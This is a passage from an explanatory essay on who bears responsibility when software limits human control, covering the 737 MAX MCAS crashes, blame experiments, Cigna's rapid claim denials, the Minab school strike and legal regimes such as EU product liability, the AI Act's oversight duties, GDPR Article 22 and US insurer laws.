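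The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board, and the same thing happened. For several minutes the captain kept control by bringing the nose back up with electric trim, which moves the stabiliser. Each time he did this, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. Pulling back on the column normally stops the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was operating. The captain then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer used too little trim, and the force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds, when the regulations allow no more than 75. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone on board.

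The pilots could have overridden MCAS with two switches, but nobody had told them that it existed. Boeing had proposed in 2016 to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background and that an existing emergency procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser would deal with any failure. But a runaway stabiliser moves continuously, and this one stopped and started. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

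Boeing had also relied on the pilots when it decided how safe MCAS needed to be. It assumed that a crew would respond correctly to an unwanted activation within three seconds, so it did not consider such an activation serious enough to require a second sensor. Boeing therefore used the pilots' supposed ability to override the software to justify a design that made them more likely to need to override it, and the pilots did not know this.

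Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in chronological order, without ranking them. Five concern Boeing's assumptions and design, the missing alert, and the lack of guidance for pilots. Three concern the miscalibrated sensor, its installation test, and the previous crew's incomplete report. In the last, alarms, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls overwhelmed the crew, who communicated poorly and struggled with the checklist. The first officer had shown similar weaknesses in training. The investigators also criticised the FAA's oversight.

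The night before, the other crew had shown that trained pilots could save the aircraft. But their captain had discussed the new sensor with the engineer before take-off, and they still needed nearly four minutes. This suggests that the second crew made real mistakes that many other crews could also have made. They were responsible for communicating poorly, but their responsibility for managing MCAS was close to nominal because they couldn't knowingly control a system they had never heard of.

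About a week after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that drew pilots' attention to the runaway stabiliser procedure, but it left MCAS unchanged. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing all 157 people on board. According to the Aviation Safety Network, the captain made two brief electric trim inputs while pulling on the column with about 100 pounds of force. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the fourth time, and the two pilots together could not hold the nose up.

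Investigators disagreed more about this crash. Ethiopia's investigators concluded that the most probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by the false reading (conclusions reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but thought the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Unusually, the NTSB published its own comments because Ethiopia had left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022). France's investigators, who had analysed the flight recorders, also thought the report played down the crew's performance, according to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*.

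Both governments had an interest to protect, since Ethiopia owns the airline and the United States had certified the aircraft. The French criticism makes it harder to dismiss the American criticism as a defence of Boeing. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes Jeff Guzzetti, a former US investigator, who fully accepted Boeing's responsibility but saw an attempt to hide "clear deficiencies by the flight crew and the airline". Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died in the crash, feared that the dispute would make people doubt the main cause of both accidents.

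Guzzetti and de Luis could both be right. Leaving out the crew's mistakes would deprive other pilots of useful lessons, but stressing them could suggest that better pilots were the remedy. Boeing had already relied on that remedy in its bulletin. After the second crash, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can correct by pulling back.

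### How outsiders divide the blame

Accidents like these can't show whether people blame the human *because* the other party is a machine, since too many other things differ. Experiments can hold those things constant. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, Americans read short accounts of a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a backup that is supposed to step in when the main driver makes a mistake, and each can be a human or a machine.

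In one kind of story, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup does nothing, so both make a mistake. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 on blame and, in the first three of the five studies, on causing the death.

| Study | Participants in the comparison | Type of story | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Written summary | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Written summary | 17.5 |
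| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Mock news article | 2.6 |

The first study also provides fairly direct evidence of a crumple zone, because participants blamed the machine less when a person was added to the system. They gave the machine 68 points when machines were both main driver and backup, but 57 when the backup was a human, although the machine had done exactly the same thing.

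But the effect was small in the sample that best represents the public. The fourth and fifth studies used the same mock articles, so the drop from 10.7 points to 2.6 is probably due more to who took part than to what they read. A gap of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is unlikely to change the outcome of many real disputes. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers in such cases, but the last study supports this warning much less than the first two do.

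In the other kind of story, the main driver is on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerves into the pedestrian. Participants overwhelmingly blamed the backup. In the first study its blame score was about 64 points higher than the main driver's, and it made little difference whether the backup was a human or a machine. The backup's mistake resembles a hard stop that blocks a correct order, or MCAS pushing down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. People seem quite willing to blame software for overruling someone who was right.

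However, participants read in the story that the human had been right. Investigators can establish this from a flight recorder after a crash, but not from a signed risk rating. The stories also didn't vary how much time or information the human had, so the experiments can't show whether people fairly account for limited control.

Awad and colleagues point out that these reactions could change behaviour. A driver who expects the car to be blamed for a bad swerve has less reason to try to correct it. They mention a similar suspicion that judges may rely on risk scores so that people will blame the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime.

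An experiment with American adults suggests that clinicians are especially likely to be blamed for harm if they reject a correct AI warning. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) described a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. Half the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, compared with about 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist if they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

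This result partly supports the fear that leads practitioners to comply with software, since the same missed diagnosis looks worse when the AI caught it. But agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection compared with not using AI. The participants may have been fair, because a warning gives a doctor a reason to look again, and ignoring it can be a real fault. Blame becomes unfair if people forget the many false warnings that the same doctor was right to reject, which is probably why the false alarm rate made a difference.

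### Doctors who sign an insurer's refusals

Many harmful decisions never lead to a single dramatic event. In 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported on how doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, refused claims. Cigna's software checked whether the tests and treatments on a claim were ones the company considered acceptable for the diagnosis. If they weren't, a company doctor signed the refusal.

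ProPublica obtained internal documents showing that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' records. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system existed to speed up payment for routine tests.

The numbers come from Cigna's own records, and former staff described how its doctors worked. Patients who sued Cigna alleged that it had broken the law by refusing claims without a proper medical review. The speed of the signatures doesn't prove that allegation or show how many of the refusals were wrong.

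Even so, 1.2 seconds is too short for a medical judgement. Nothing in ProPublica's account suggests that the software prevented doctors from rejecting its results, so they had more formal power than the caseworker with the locked rating. If the former employees' account is accurate, the doctors' responsibility for each refusal was largely nominal, but they were actually responsible for signing as reviewers when they knew they had reviewed nothing. The company was responsible for a process that made such signatures routine.

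The patients sued the company, not the individual doctors. This fits Elish's account of when operators escape blame, because there was no sudden accident with one person at the controls, and the first widely read story described a company-wide method. A story about a single refusal that led to a death might have named the doctor.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children; other reports put it above 170. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps select targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

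Reports that cite US officials attribute the strike on a school in Iran to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir denied there was any evidence against its software. But former military leaders in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* thought the site had probably been on a target list the military had compiled over decades, and that people would have checked it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They were describing how the military normally selects such targets, which doesn't establish what happened in this case.

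Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did "not know exactly" how the military had used Claude in the strike, according to Aliran. He also said the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

Knowing that a human made the final decision tells us who had the role, but not how much control they had. A reviewer with two days and recent satellite images could have found the school and would be responsible for missing it. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, describes operators who have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check each target. An operator with a few moments and an old file could do little more than approve the target. The public evidence doesn't show which of these situations applied at Minab.

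The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report*, an opinion piece from summer 2026, says the Pentagon's investigation was already complete but Congress had not seen the results. Until the findings are public, over-reliance on AI has been reported as a cause but not established.

Blaming AI could also shield people from blame. If the military never updated a record showing a school as part of a military compound, then whoever maintained that record bears some responsibility, however Maven used it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing practice can produce the same errors faster. He added that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would help prevent civilian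 harm, and so don't get them. The officials who decide what to ask for usually have little to do with any particular strike, and the person who gives final approval can't add a missing safeguard.

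## Who is liable in law

A patient with HIV who takes warfarin arrives at a hospital one night with a severe lung infection. The best treatment is trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic from the Philadelphia trial. The doctor knows the risk of bleeding and plans to monitor the patient closely, but the ordering software blocks the combination, and only a pharmacist can override it. Nobody in the pharmacy answers the phone until morning. By then the infection has permanently damaged the patient's lungs.

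This case is invented. The delays that stopped the trial harmed nobody, but they show how such an injury could happen. The patient could sue the doctor, the hospital or the company that made the software, and would have to prove something different against each. The details vary by country and by American state.

| Defendant | Type of claim | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Professional negligence | The doctor's care fell below a competent standard, and proper care would probably have prevented the injury |
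| Hospital, for its staff | Vicarious liability | An employee was negligent while doing their job |
| Hospital, for its own conduct | Direct negligence | The hospital chose, configured or staffed the block carelessly, and this caused the injury |
| Software maker | Product liability | The software was a defective product, and the defect caused the injury |

### The doctor

Under an English rule from the 1957 Bolam case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. Since the 1997 Bolitho case, that body's opinion must also stand up to logical analysis. American courts ask what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done, and usually need expert witnesses to establish this.

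The doctor still has a duty to the patient after the software blocks the drug. Since the doctor chose the right drug, the experts would have to consider what a competent doctor does next. That might mean ringing the pharmacy again, waking a senior colleague, getting the drug from an emergency cupboard or starting the next best treatment. A doctor who tried all of these has a good defence, but one who rang once and went back to other patients may not.

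A soft stop, a warning the doctor can dismiss, would leave the doctor more exposed to liability, because the doctor would have to justify either following the warning or dismissing it. In 2019 MedTech Dive reported that legal scholars thought decision support software may give doctors a defence to liability. The scholars also warned that the law could eventually hold doctors liable for not following a correct AI recommendation, even a non-standard one.

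The patient must also prove causation. In the Barnett case of 1968, an English hospital doctor sent home a night watchman who was vomiting after drinking tea, and the watchman died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found the doctor negligent but rejected the claim because treatment would have come too late to save him. Similarly, if nobody was on duty in the pharmacy, a second call would have achieved nothing, so the doctor's failure to make it didn't cause the injury. The doctor is then like Bob, who didn't try to call the police and didn't know the phones were dead. The doctor may be morally responsible for not trying, but negligence law awards no damages for that alone.

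Delay makes causation especially hard to prove. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a doctor's mistake had delayed a man's cancer treatment and cut his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment. Some American states, including Massachusetts, allow compensation for the lost chance itself. The patient with the lung infection could therefore win in one place and lose in another on the same medical evidence.

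### The hospital

An employer is usually vicariously liable for negligence that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This helps patients because hospitals and their insurers can pay. But a hospital is vicariously liable only if an employee was negligent. If the software's block gives the doctor a complete defence, the hospital can use the same defence unless another employee was at fault, such as a pharmacist who ignored the phone. It is also harder to hold a hospital liable for doctors who are independent contractors, as many American doctors are.

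The patient's better claim may be against the hospital for its own conduct. In Thompson v. Nason Hospital (1991), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that hospitals owe patients several direct duties, including a duty to adopt and enforce adequate rules for their care. The patient must show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the procedure that created the harm, and that its negligence was a substantial factor in the injury. A hard stop that depends on an unstaffed pharmacy fits this claim well.

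English law can also hold a health authority liable for how it organises care. In Bull v Devon Area Health Authority, a hospital could not get a suitably senior doctor to a mother of twins in time. The second twin was born more than an hour after the first and suffered severe brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the authority liable because its system for summoning doctors had been inadequate or had broken down without a good explanation.

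A blocked override can weaken the claim against the doctor and strengthen the one against the hospital. A log of refused orders and unanswered calls could be evidence that the hospital knew about the problem. If the hospital keeps no log, there is less evidence against it, but a court can still find that it should have known, particularly now that a published trial has reported delays of this kind.

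The hospital could reply that the block prevents more injuries than it causes. This is a serious defence because negligence law requires reasonable care, and no safety rule is right for every patient. But studies of hard stops have mostly measured what doctors order, so the hospital may struggle to prove a net benefit to patients. Even if it can, it still has to explain why the block had no emergency route at night.

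### The software maker in American law

Product liability usually applies to things such as drugs, cars and machines, and American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Evans and Pasquale argue in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* that software regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seems to count as a medical product. If so, injured patients could bring the kinds of claims they already bring over other medical products.

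Whether a doctor can independently evaluate a tool's recommendations affects how closely the FDA regulates it. According to MedTech Dive, the agency planned in 2019 to concentrate on software that is used for serious conditions and makes recommendations a doctor cannot independently evaluate. By Evans and Pasquale's argument, a maker that gives doctors less basis for their own judgement would therefore also be more exposed to product liability.

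The patient might argue that the software's design was defective because it offered no emergency route, or that the maker failed to warn of dangerous delays. If the hospital wrote the rule itself with a general tool for creating alerts, the maker can argue that the hospital created the defect. That argument is much weaker if the software came with the rule already switched on. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on how to divide liability for AI tools in health care, and suggests that cases about older decision tools may offer guidance.

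### The learned intermediary

Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices have a special defence in most American states. They normally have to warn only the doctor about a product's risks, and the doctor, as the "learned intermediary", decides what to tell the patient. A federal appeals court introduced the phrase in 1966, in Sterling Drug v. Cornish.

The reasoning is that patients can't get the product without a doctor, and that the doctor knows both the product and the patient and weighs the risks for each patient. A maker that has given the doctor an adequate warning has therefore informed someone who can use the information.

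Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug maker can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, but courts have refused to apply it when nobody weighs the risks for the individual patient. In Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine he took at a mass immunisation clinic. No doctor had weighed the risks for him, so the court held that the maker had to ensure that a warning reached the people who took the vaccine. Under the American Law Institute's later summary of product liability law, warning the health care provider is enough if the provider is "in a position to reduce the risks of harm".

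The doctor facing the hard stop can't serve as that intermediary, because even if the maker had warned every doctor that the block might delay urgent treatment, this doctor still couldn't have lifted it. The pharmacist is a more plausible intermediary, but only when someone is there to answer. The maker might also point to the hospital committee that approved the block, but the committee never sees the patient, so it can't make an individual judgement about them.

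Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* warns makers that they could lose this defence, or even be liable for malpractice, if their AI overrides or bypasses doctors. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* considers the defence stronger when an AI system and a human doctor make the same recommendation. That is plausible if the doctor reached the recommendation independently, but if the software allowed only one answer, the agreement is no evidence that the doctor exercised judgement.

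Both law firms are predicting how courts will rule. The defence also generally covers only failures to warn, so a maker that can still use it could face a claim that the missing emergency route was a design defect.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, settles whether software is a product by including it in the definition. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must amend their laws to comply by 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products, so much of the software now in hospitals will remain under the old rules. Northern Ireland must also implement the new directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, but the rest of the UK is not bound by it.

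The patient must prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use. It is foreseeable that some patients will need both drugs, and that some will need them at night.

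The directive also helps patients who can't inspect the software. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as other hospitals' complaints about the block. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

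Two other provisions make it harder for a maker to shift liability to the practitioner. A maker's liability to the patient isn't reduced even if a third party, such as the doctor or hospital, also contributed to the injury. The maker also can't exclude that liability by contract, so a licence clause that makes doctors responsible for every order would not defeat the patient's claim. National law may still let the maker recover part of the money from the hospital, and the two would then argue about control in a second case.

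A hospital could count as a manufacturer if it developed the software for its own use or substantially modified someone else's. Switching on a hard stop from a settings menu probably wouldn't qualify, because a modification is substantial only if the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee it. A hospital that programmed a new kind of block would be more likely to count as a manufacturer. Patients can still sue doctors and hospitals for negligence under national law.

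The new rules would do little for the family with the grandmother, because they compensate only for death, personal injury, property damage and data loss. The family could claim only if a wrong risk rating caused something like a medically recognised psychological injury.

### What the AI Act requires of human oversight

Some laws try to prevent harm by requiring a person to take part in the decision. *The Ironies of Automation Law* (Jones, 2015) examines five attempts to regulate automation and finds that simply inserting or removing a human tends to backfire. It opens with the American warship Vincennes, which shot down a passenger jet carrying 290 people in 1988. The crew could have challenged the radar system's identification of the jet as an enemy, but none of them was willing to.

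The EU's AI Act specifies what people overseeing high-risk AI systems must be able to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output in any particular situation. Providers must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

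Deployers also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. A hospital that bought software with a working override and then disabled the override for everyone would have trouble meeting these requirements.

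A signature alone doesn't satisfy either article. A doctor who signs an order without being able to change it lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. But neither article requires the person who signs to be the overseer. If the hospital gives a pharmacist the power to lift the block, the system may comply even though the doctor still can't lift it. The pharmacist would then have the legally recognised control, and the doctor's responsibility for the blocked order could remain nominal.

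The strictest rule concerns AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control if they consider it disproportionate. Wagner's border guards work in an area where the second check may be missing.

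None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include credit scoring and the sorting of emergency calls. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

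Medical devices may get different treatment before then. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a December 2025 Commission proposal to remove them from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping a power to add requirements later. But Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that they kept their high-risk status in the 2026 changes.

The Act also doesn't cover many of the most rigid tools. Its definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people, so a block on two named drugs or a form that adds up fixed points probably falls outside it. Where the Act does apply, a breach could help an injured patient's claim, because a court applying the new product liability rules must presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. A medical AI system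 with no usable override could be presumed defective on this basis once Article 14 applies to it.

### SCHUFA and the question of who decided

EU data protection law covers simple software as well as AI. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

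An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each result. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar division of labour between two companies in *Case C-634/21* (2023). A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA refused to reveal how it had weighted the factors in her score. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

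The court treated the score itself as the decision, although the bank was the decision-maker in name. It reasoned that "decision" has a broad meaning, that SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and that the score significantly affected the applicant. On the last point, it relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score played the "determining role".

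The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it, so OQ could not get the explanation she was entitled to. By treating the score as the decision, the court put the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which knew how it worked.

The ruling showed that an automated score can still fall under Article 22 when a human step follows it. According to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, the court reaffirmed this in a case about a mobile phone contract, even though the phone company might be considered the ultimate decision-maker. The original ruling didn't make all credit scoring illegal, and it left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

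datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case from September 2025, in which an energy supplier confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. The data protection authority reconstructed the process, found no human involvement in the rejection, and applied Article 22 of the GDPR to the agency that had supplied the score.

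The SCHUFA test depends on how closely results follow the score. Like Douer and Meyer's measure, it therefore can't distinguish a bank employee who considers every file and nearly always agrees with the score from one who isn't allowed to disagree. This difference matters a great deal for the employee's responsibility, though it may not matter much to the applicant, since the score settles the outcome either way.

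If a European agency used a tool like Allegheny County's, the high-risk preset would probably not count as the decision under the test, because Allegheny staff often departed from it. A locked risk rating that determined what happened to a family would be more likely to count. The agency could still argue that the rating wasn't solely automated because a caseworker had answered the questions. That argument is stronger when the answers require judgement than when the caseworker only copies facts from a file.

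The hard stop might also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. If nobody can lift it, the refusal of treatment is a fully automated decision based on the patient's health data, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for automated decisions that use such data. No ruling has established that Article 22 applies to a drug block, and the argument would be weaker if a pharmacist really reviewed each refusal.

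European data protection authorities have long held that human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the person overseeing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it. By that standard, a caseworker's signature is not human oversight if the caseworker can't change the rating. The Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the change.

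### Meaningful involvement in the UK

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act's provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

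The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what qualifies. A signature is hard to call meaningful if the person signing has no power to change the result, since that person takes no real part in the decision. It should not qualify either if the signer could change the result but never reads the file, though an outsider would find this harder to prove.

Failing the test of meaningful human involvement has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. British organisations may now make most significant decisions by software alone, as long as they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. An organisation that can't offer meaningful involvement can therefore often lawfully admit that the software decides and provide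 a proper appeal, instead of pretending that a person decides.

British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it. They could decide that a lender's employee was meaningfully involved even if a score from another company nearly always determined the outcome.

### American laws on refusing medical care

Several American states have made rules for health insurers, whose doctors sometimes approve software's refusals in seconds, as Cigna's reportedly did. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the individual circumstances.

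A reviewer who signs a batch of refusals without opening the records doesn't meet this standard. Arizona's law, in effect since July 2026, goes further by requiring the reviewer to exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars the companies that review claims from using automated systems to make adverse determinations, even in part, and lets the state insurance commissioner audit how they use these systems.

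These laws define the reviewer's task better than simply requiring human approval would. But they are harder to enforce, because a refusal letter looks the same whether the doctor spent ten minutes on the case or one second. Regulators would need the software's records of how long the file was open, which documents the doctor viewed and how often doctors departed from its results. They would also need to know whether the insurer penalises doctors who approve more care than the software recommends.

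California's rule against delay protects patients from insurers' software, but it doesn't cover the software hospitals use to order drugs. If an insurer's program delayed the antibiotic because it classified the drug as medically unnecessary, that would break the law. When the hospital's hard stop causes the same delay, the patient has to rely on negligence and product liability.
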